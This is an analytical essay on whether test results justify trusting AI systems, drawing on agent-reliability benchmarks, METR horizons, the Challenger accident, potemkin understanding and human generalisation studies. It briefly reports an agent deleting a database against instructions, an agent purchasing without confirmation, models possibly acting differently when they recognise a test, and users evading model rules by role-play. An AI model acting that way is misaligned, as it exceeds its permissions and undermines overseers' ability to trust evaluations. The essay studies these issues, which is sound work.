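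Lohn also shows that a system with a high success rate per decision can still have a high failure rate per hour. A system that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the most lenient of the aviation targets, it would need an accuracy of 99.999997%, unless the rest of the machine could catch its mistakes.

### When the trials stop counting

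All these calculations assume that the trials resemble later use. Google's cars had avoided snow, so their miles were evidence about driving in fair weather. AI developers usually test systems on examples held back from training but drawn from the same collection, and Lohn points out that real use brings other kinds of examples. In his experiments, performance declined gradually as the examples became less familiar. A small change in conditions may therefore reduce performance only slightly, but the 3/n bound cannot be used to estimate the drop.

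A software update causes a similar problem. Strictly speaking, n returns to zero because the new version has no record. The old miles are still some evidence, since a car with slightly better pedestrian detection can probably still stop at a red light. A Bayesian would count those miles at a discount, but someone has to judge how large the discount should be, because an update can also introduce new faults. Kalra and Paddock note that confirming each improvement statistically would take many millions of miles.

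The miles may also be less independent than they look. A hundred cars running the same software in the same city on the same dry afternoon meet many of the same conditions, so we may learn less from a million such miles than from a much shorter record from varied places.

Records can also mislead because of how people select them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and compared the new results with those already recorded. Where scores varied, recorded passes tended to come out worse the second time and recorded failures better. These changes cancelled out in the average over all tasks, so the overall score did not reveal them. Someone who trusts an agent with a task because it succeeded once will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably it can do that task.

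### Frequent success and dependable success

Today's AI agents fail at demanding work often enough that anyone can measure the failure rate. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* ran one agent five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 all five times.

A larger experiment gave similar results. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, and a program checked whether the model had made the required changes to the company's records and no others. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, succeeded in 66.5% of individual attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time.

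If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them, far less than the share in these results. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, while it succeeds at others almost every time. This helps a user who can find out which tasks it tends to fail. But even on a task with 20 successes in 20 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%.

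The model that succeeds on the most tasks may not be the most dependable. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each programming task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 for only 9. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while someone who needs a single attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

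The best-known measure of progress in AI agents also depends on the success rate chosen. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In May 2026 the estimated horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%, a drop of more than four-fifths.

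The figure of 16 hours is uncertain, because METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks. In January METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in the set, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The 50% figure is an average, and success rates vary among tasks of the same length. On tasks of about its horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

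METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the curve kept its shape up to 99%, the two figures for Claude Mythos Preview would imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but nobody has checked whether it does. Even 99% reliability would be a poor standard for driving, where there is one death per 100 million miles.

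Defenders can reply that dependable performance is improving as well. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of 15 models released over about two years, found only small gains in overall reliability. Progress was moderate on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and there was hardly any on GAIA, which involves web research and handling files.

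Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measures. METR's 80% horizon rises whenever a model gets better at longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from success, so they ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0.36 if the agent passes it four times out of five. By this measure, a model can become much more capable without becoming more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

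Newer models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, and their stated confidence matched their results better. But many models still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The study used only one software set-up for each benchmark and kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. The published paper acknowledges that readers found a mistake in an earlier version's consistency calculation.

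Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable on its own. If a task is reversible and failure would do little harm, a few hundred varied successes may be enough evidence.

### Challenger and the risks that people survive

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without such a loss.

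Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the rule of three, the 24 successful flights before the accident were compatible with a loss rate as high as one in eight. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

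Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several of the earlier flights. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the point of failure, which officials described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort before the next.

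The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers and managers would find an unexpected problem, analyse it and judge the risk acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, they came to regard the problem as normal and judged the next, slightly worse one against it. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's rules, so following them more strictly would not have saved the crew.

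Part of NASA's mistake was counting flights with damaged seals as successes because the crews came home. If it had counted the damage as a kind of failure, as the Virginia researchers counted teenagers' near misses, it would have had a good deal of evidence that the joint was dangerous.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list include one in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it, and another in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. When a lapse is less serious, such as a skipped confirmation that causes no harm, the user may forgive it and stop insisting on confirmations. She may have approved a hundred of the agent's commands without any harm, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3%. But she was reading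 those commands and could have stopped a bad one. If she stops reading them, she is relying on the agent in conditions that the hundred trials did not cover.

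## Whether a test made for people is valid for an AI system

In the ten-mile calculation, nearly all the confidence in a new driver came from what the authority already knew about people. The second premise of the licence argument is that a pass means the same for an AI system as for a person. This is true only if that knowledge also applies to the AI system or something else takes its place.

### Passing the test and being human

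Gavran argues that we trust licensed drivers because they are human as well as because they passed a test. People, he says, are predictable enough that an examiner can judge from a short drive how someone drives in general. When a driver becomes less predictable, because of failing eyesight or a few drinks, society restricts their driving. He draws a parallel with software, where a few tests of a colleague's program are reassuring because other programmers know roughly how people think and where they make mistakes. An AI system could make stranger mistakes, so he wants far more tests, and preferably a formal model. This is a precise mathematical description of how the program should behave, which a tool can use to generate tests.

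In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out that a road test does little to test common sense or the ability to cope with a new and confusing situation. The licensing process addresses these indirectly, through a minimum age, supervised instruction and an official's brief look at how the candidate behaves. Koopman and Wagner think this is enough for people because society has long experience of how people develop, and because drivers must carry insurance.

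To get a driving licence, a person must pass a test and be at least sixteen. The age requirement is a stand-in for maturity, which on the road includes noticing that something is wrong, backing off before it becomes dangerous and allowing for other people's mistakes. Age is a crude measure of this, and Ohio's 18-year-old beginners crashed more than its 16-year-olds. But a self-driving system has no equivalent measure, and Koopman and Wagner see no way to judge its maturity by testing alone.

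The Navy also certifies aircraft and qualifies pilots separately. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, naval engineers certify an aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. Qualifying the pilot depends largely on a commanding officer's trust in the pilot's decisions when conditions are abnormal. The dissertation also analyses flight tests of an autonomous system doing a pilot's task. The system completed the task under controlled conditions but not in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. The tests covered only one system and one task, but the system failed in the kind of situation where the Navy relies on trust in the pilot.

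### What the examiner takes for granted

A driving examiner assumes that a candidate who stops for a pedestrian has seen the pedestrian, but an AI system can respond correctly after misreading the scene. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots a 21-question physics test that had never appeared online, and ran each question 30 times. Many questions included a drawing, which the chatbots had to describe before answering. On a question about liquid on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the drawing wrongly in 23 of 30 runs but chose the correct answer every time, because its mistake happened to affect only one of the wrong options.

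Another drawing showed a drone flying straight across a river while a boat travelled along the river. About 84% of students correctly answered that the drone moves faster as seen from the boat. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer in all 30 runs because it misread the drone's direction, though it then applied the physics correctly. Chatbots looking at drawings are very different from cars with purpose-built sensors, so these results are little evidence of how well a self-driving car sees. But they do show that a correct answer from a machine is weaker evidence of correct perception than an examiner would assume it to be from a person.

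Common sense includes working out what other people know and what they will do next. A driver who sees that a cyclist hasn't noticed her car expects the cyclist to pull out. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested these two steps separately in small language models. Llama-3.1-8B identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have done better. When the researchers reminded the model of the character's state of mind, its score on behaviour rose to 63.2%. The model evidently had some ability that it wasn't using without the reminder, and larger models may need less prompting. But a driving examiner doesn't need to check whether a teenager who knows that a cyclist hasn't seen her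 will use that knowledge.

The examiner also counts on the candidate's fear of injury, which makes people slow down in fog even where no rule requires it. An AI system has no body to injure. Developers can build in caution by other means, and computers don't get drunk or distracted by phones. Fear is an unreliable safeguard in people, as the teenagers in the Virginia study showed when they began driving alone. A machine could therefore do without fear, but someone has to check that whatever replaces it works when the system's perception is uncertain.

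That requires the system to recognise when something is wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that people who make mistakes in calculus are also likely to say "I don't know" when asked about it, while language models express as much confidence when they are wrong as when they are right. Rabanser and colleagues found some improvement since then, with newer models' stated confidence matching their results better. For cars, Koopman and Wagner list as an unsolved problem how a system can detect that it has left its operating domain, the conditions in which it is permitted to work. The naval dissertation offers a partial answer for sensor problems, using simulation to work out how far an aircraft's sensors can degrade before the system has too little information about its surroundings to make sound decisions.

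### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal account of why short exams work for people. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts cases into those that fit and those that don't. If X is the set of all relevant cases, an interpretation of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1},

which assigns 1 to a case that fits and 0 to a case that doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The interpretations that people might hold, right or wrong, make up the set F_h, and those that language models might hold make up F_l.

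A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of cases such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on every case in S is f\*. A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept, because every human misunderstanding gives a wrong answer to at least one of them.

Leap years make a small example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Suppose people misunderstand this rule in only two ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year, and others think a year ending in 00 never is.

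| Is it a leap year? | Correct rule | Person who thinks "every fourth year" | Person who thinks "never if it ends in 00" | Program that uses "every fourth year" but has memorised 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2100 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

For people, 1900 and 2000 form a keystone set because 1900 exposes the first mistake and 2000 exposes the second. A person who gets both right knows the rule. The program in the last column also gets both right, but it fails on 2100. An examiner could add 2100 to the exam, but a program that had memorised that year as well would fail on 2200.

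Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding* when it answers a keystone set correctly but holds a wrong interpretation. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept in the same ways as people. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exam would still work if models made quite different mistakes from people, as long as each mistake produced a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. A critic therefore has to show that models make mistakes the exam misses, not just that they make strange ones.

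Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one test to different groups of people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply their standard, *measurement invariance*, to AI:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X stands for the test scores, F for their distribution, ξ for the trait the test is meant to measure, y for a particular level of that trait, and g for a group. If two groups of drivers are equally skilled, the examiner's marks should have the same distribution in both. If they don't, the same mark indicates a different level of skill in each group.

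Personality questionnaires word some statements in reverse, so a model that picks the same option every time can score near the human average on each trait. That score looks human but reflects only the repeated answer. Sühr and colleagues object mainly to reading human traits into such scores. Their objection has more force against someone who infers that a car is a careful driver because it completed a certain route than against someone who claims only that it completed the route.

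### How often models fail after passing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested for potemkins, using definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined by judging whether an example fitted, producing an example under set conditions, or editing one so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

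| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These are error rates on concepts that the model had defined correctly. The published classification rates are twice as high because the researchers scaled them so that 1 would represent guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 28% is better than guessing but poor for a system that has just given the right definition.

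In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues made the exam stricter by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions before counting a concept as passed. The models that met this standard did only modestly better on further questions.

In a second experiment, whenever a model answered an exam question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. Across nine models, the grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins but then marked that answer wrong.

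A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the idea that a correct definition shows understanding, even in people. Students memorise definitions and stock problems, pass the exam and still can't apply what they have learned. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the same tasks to people. The post's author guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. Without a human comparison, though, the experiment can't show how much better a correct definition predicts understanding in a person than in a model.

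Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but related work suggests that the gap has not closed. In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), models could often describe what a new Chinese word meant but not restore the expression it came from. The researchers note that such exercises are rare in the text that models learn from. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models noticed faults in altered definitions, and every model missed the faults in 69 of them. In 62 of those, the alteration was structural, such as leaving out a qualifying phrase. Claude Opus 4.6 once supplied the missing element in its reasoning and still accepted the incomplete definition. Some of the omissions were slight enough that a busy engineer might well miss them too.

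### Mistakes that people and models share

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up some of the assumptions that an examiner relies on. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence of this from models trained only on text, whose internal representations of colour words are arranged much as people perceive the colours.

AI systems also make some of the same mistakes as people. Schneier and Sanders note that small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they can change people's answers in opinion polls. Users can also get round a model's rules with tricks that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that a request is a joke. When researchers gave an earlier chatbot a standard physics test, its wrong answers often matched students' common misconceptions.

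The newer physics results suggest the opposite. GPT-5.2 gave at least one wrong answer on 11 of the 21 questions, and its most frequent wrong answer matched the students' on only four of them. It was wrong in at most 20% of runs on those four. On every question it got wrong more often than that, students who answered incorrectly mostly chose a different wrong answer. Tufino and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode for this comparison. Switching it on raised the average score from 73% to about 85%, but the model still got the drone question wrong almost every time.

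Models may also be able to predict human errors without being prone to them. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models had moderate success at predicting which wrong answer students would choose most often, but most did no better than chance at predicting which one students would choose least often. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the associations that people and 21 models have with abstract words. Every model's associations differed from people's much more than people's differed from one another's, while the models' associations were similar to each other.

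If an AI system shares people's assumptions in one area, that is therefore only weak evidence that it shares them in another. A model can learn to arrange colours as people do and still fail at a simple inference. The survey describes models that could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. Nearly all this evidence concerns language models. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of human drivers may have picked up more human habits than a language model does, or different ones, so it would need its own comparison with people.

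### What repeated testing can repair

A defender can accept all of this and reply that an AI system doesn't need to be like a person, because testers can examine it in ways they can't examine a person. They can run it through the same junction a million times, slightly changing the moment when a child steps out. They can simulate crashes without hurting anyone. They can reset it to the same starting point, change one detail and see what difference that makes. They can also study its internal workings, whereas an examiner can only watch how a teenager drives. The defender argues that with this much evidence, testers don't need the assumptions about people that a driving test relies on.

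Many British learners near the borderline owed their driving test result to luck. With a machine, testers can remove nearly all of that luck by repeating the test. Repetition also exposes failures that an average hides. GPT-5.2 was wrong about the drone in all 30 runs and right almost every time on many other questions, although Schneier and Sanders thought that AI errors came at seemingly random times. Testers can find a consistent weakness like the one about the drone and warn people about it.

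Resetting the system also helps to explain its failures. On one physics question, GPT-5.2 was wrong 97% of the time when the wording included "comoving", a term with a special meaning in relativity. When Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time. The same experiment wouldn't work on one student, who would remember the first version. But such experiments are possible only while the original system is available. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro used in this study less than four months after releasing it, so a regulator would have to require developers to keep a copy.

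Repeated testing is a better argument for trusting an AI system than the comparison with a driving licence. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a model which scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind, whether or not it thinks as people do. If testers could sample the situations a car will meet in use, they could estimate how often it fails without assuming that it understands them as a person would. The estimate would also depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use, which is uncertain for models that can recognise a test.

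Researchers at the University of Michigan have begun to design such tests for cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out a "Driver Licensing Test" for automated vehicles and a separate "Driving Intelligence Test". In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), testers used a dummy car and a dummy child on a track to check how a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving feature handled a vehicle turning left and a pedestrian crossing where there was no crosswalk. The car passed all ten sampled cases at about 20 miles per hour, and the testers needed no help from its software. Ten passes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26% in cases like these. More passes would lower that limit, but they would not show how the car handles situations other than the two tested.

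Simulation can cover far more situations, but only ones that somebody already knows about. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who records 100 million miles of driving, uses the recordings to build 10 billion miles of simulation and checks the results with 10 million miles on the road. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there were a thousand kinds of event that rare, about 370 of them would be missing, and cars on the road would meet one of the missing kinds about every 270,000 miles. If one in 370 of those encounters killed someone, they alone would cause about as many fatal crashes per mile as American drivers have now.

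A simulator can rearrange recorded situations, and engineers can add dangers they have imagined, so the real gap may be smaller. It still includes situations that nobody recorded or imagined. Examiners don't test teenagers on these either, and some teenagers handle them badly. But an examiner can at least expect a teenager to notice that something is odd and slow down, and the maturity requirement exists to support that expectation.

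Inspecting the system's internal workings could in principle fill part of the gap, if engineers could use them to predict how it would respond to something new. So far they can do this only in part. The colour research, for example, found how a model arranges its colour words, but that isn't enough to predict what the model will do with them. Koopman and Wagner point out that systems built by machine learning lack a design that people can follow, so engineers cannot trace each test back to a decision someone made.

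For the situations that tests miss, they want evidence from the developer of rigorous engineering, including proof that nobody trained the system on the data reserved for checking its safety. This is probably the closest equivalent to requiring a driver to be at least sixteen, since both provide indirect evidence of behavior in untested situations. But licensing authorities have generations of experience with sixteen-year-olds, while good practice in machine learning is still taking shape. Until that changes, the authority will learn less from an AI system passing a test than from a person passing the same test.

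## How people generalise from one AI success to the next task

A test covers only certain tasks, but people who deploy an AI system usually want to use it for others too. A manager who has seen an AI assistant summarise reports well may wonder whether it can also answer customers' complaints. She probably has no test for that, so she has to guess from the summaries. If a new colleague had written them, a guess that the colleague could also answer complaints would often be right, because people who do one kind of office work well tend to do related kinds well.

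AI systems perform less evenly across tasks than people do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The researchers called this a "jagged technological frontier". The time allowed can matter as much as the subject. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a comparison published in 2025 in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have since become better at long tasks, but the same review reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

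### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its performance on another. They define the *human generalisation function*, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief, after seeing how model f answered question x′, that it will answer a different question x correctly.

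Researchers used an online survey to measure how people generalise from one AI answer to the next. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered another question, and could change their estimate. The researchers did not name the model. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from school mathematics and law to logic puzzles.

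For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing whether the first was answered correctly didn't change people's beliefs about the second. To find pairs that did change beliefs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They then tested BERT on 492 new pairs. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning it had an 81% chance of ranking a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and predicting only from whether the first answer was right gave 0.60. People's inferences are therefore fairly predictable, even when they are wrong. According to BERT's predictions, people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

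In a smaller study, participants judged answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a language model had given them. Their confidence matched later performance better when the answers came from people. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, but *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) also found that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI system's.

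### Why a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in actual use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. A better model has more correct answers, which raises t. But its successes also change h, because they affect what people ask it to do.

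Suppose a clinic manager is choosing between two AI assistants that can summarise letters and check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. She watches each assistant write ten summaries, then decides what to use it for. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong summary loses 1 point and a wrong prescription check loses 10. The figures are invented. If p is the chance of a correct check, using an assistant for checks is worthwhile only when p − 10(1 − p) is above zero, so p must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

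| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries correct | 90% | 99% |
| Prescription checks correct | 50% | 70% |
| Mistakes she sees in ten summaries | 1 | 0 |
| Her belief that a prescription check will be correct | 80% | 92% |
| What she uses it for | Summaries | Summaries and checks |
| Share of its work that is correct | 90% | 84.5% |
| Points per 100 of each task it is given | 80 | −132 |

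The newer assistant is better at both tasks, but it does more harm because its perfect summaries led the manager to trust it with prescriptions. If she had used it only for summaries, it would have earned 98 points.

To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models, then compared those beliefs with the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's beliefs best, scoring 0.569, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, fitted them worst, scoring 0.466. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, the order reversed, with Alpaca scoring 0.392 and GPT-4 scoring 0.379.

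That last gap is small and may be partly chance. The penalty is so heavy that the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and it implies that people were on average a little over 60% confident in both models on those questions. Making fewer mistakes therefore barely improves GPT-4's score. Someone who gave both models the same questions would still do better with GPT-4. The danger comes from giving the stronger model harder or riskier work, as the clinic manager did.

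Some of the failures would surprise most people. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in a football team, then failed on an almost identical question. The eight models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be no easier to predict.

Gans compares an AI model to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The supports are things the model knows, and the long spans are where it is likely to go wrong. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span and makes the whole bridge safer, but the person crossing still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. A developer could make the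 spans more even by adding supports only to the longest ones, if it knew where they were.

### Judging AI by what people find difficult

People may misjudge AI systems because they assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. A teacher who sees a pupil fail an easy sum can reasonably expect the pupil to fail harder ones, but the same inference about an AI system may be wrong.

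Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems people found hard than the ones people found easy, but participants still expected it to do worse on the hard ones. This effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results, so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people.

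In another experiment, participants chose between a person and ChatGPT for 60 problems and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use ChatGPT only for the hard problems. When ChatGPT had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, and most people in both groups found the best policy. Still, a human manner seems to encourage people to generalise about an AI as they would about a person.

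Later evidence is mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one error and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams and those who saw them on hard ones, although projection predicts that errors on easy diagrams should lower bids more. All the tasks were of one kind and the errors followed a simple pattern, so people may accept strange failures when they can see where to expect them.

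People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over between quite different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. When a participant's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher.

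Biswas and colleagues assume that an AI system's success at one task should not change a rational person's expectations about another. That seems too strict, since a system that does well at one task may be generally well made. Participants' slow learning is harder to defend. They revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, so a mistaken first impression would last. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

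Asking the system whether it can do the next task is not much help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. They were still overconfident after seeing a record of their own failures, though some much less so.

### Watson and the sepsis alarm

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and hospitals later adopted it to look for connections between symptoms that staff might have missed. According to the robotics and machine learning blog Caches to Caches, it made a number of recommendations that could have seriously harmed patients if doctors had simply followed them. IBM has said that it is fully focused on patient safety. The post doesn't give Watson's error rate or report whether anyone came to harm, so we can't use it to compare Watson with doctors. But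 the quiz win was weak evidence that Watson would be safe in a hospital, because a patient's symptoms may fit several illnesses and a mistake can kill, whereas quiz clues have short answers that the producers already know and a mistake only loses a contestant some money.

A good result for the Epic sepsis model at one hospital was weak evidence of how well it would do the same job on different patients at another. Epic, which supplies hospital record systems, built the model to warn staff which patients were at risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. At 0.83, the model usually gave higher risk scores to patients who developed sepsis than to those who didn't,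 while at 0.47 it did slightly worse than a coin toss.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. A hospital in any of the four systems would have been right to trust it to rank patients well. But most of its alarms were still false, which can happen with a high AUC when an illness is uncommon. In an invented example, if 5 in 100 patients develop sepsis and the alarm sounds for 4 of them and for 14 of the other 95, only 4 of its 18 alarms are real.

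The researchers advise every hospital that uses the model to test it on its own patients and plan for false alarms. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, also recommends that models be tested in varied hospitals and that developers report how many cases a model catches and how many of its alarms are real, at the alarm setting that staff would use. But health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them locally.

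### What it costs to refuse

Refusing to trust an AI on the next task can also be a mistake. In the mathematics experiment, people did better than ChatGPT on the easy problems. Someone who saw this and therefore refused to use ChatGPT on the hard problems would have solved 23% of them instead of 66%.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar problem with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions with advice that people have vetted. Parents rated a large majority of its answers as very useful. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as misunderstanding which question about car seats someone was asking. The other half saw equally useless but stranger mistakes. Of those who saw the strange mistakes, 39% then chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of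 those who saw the strange mistakes (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the others (about 15) went on to use Dewey. Wider trust in it would have been justified, at least for the kinds of question it was built to answer.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who overrate or underrate an AI system. Workers who overrate it hand over work they should have done themselves. Those who underrate it avoid some of this harm but also lose some of the benefit.

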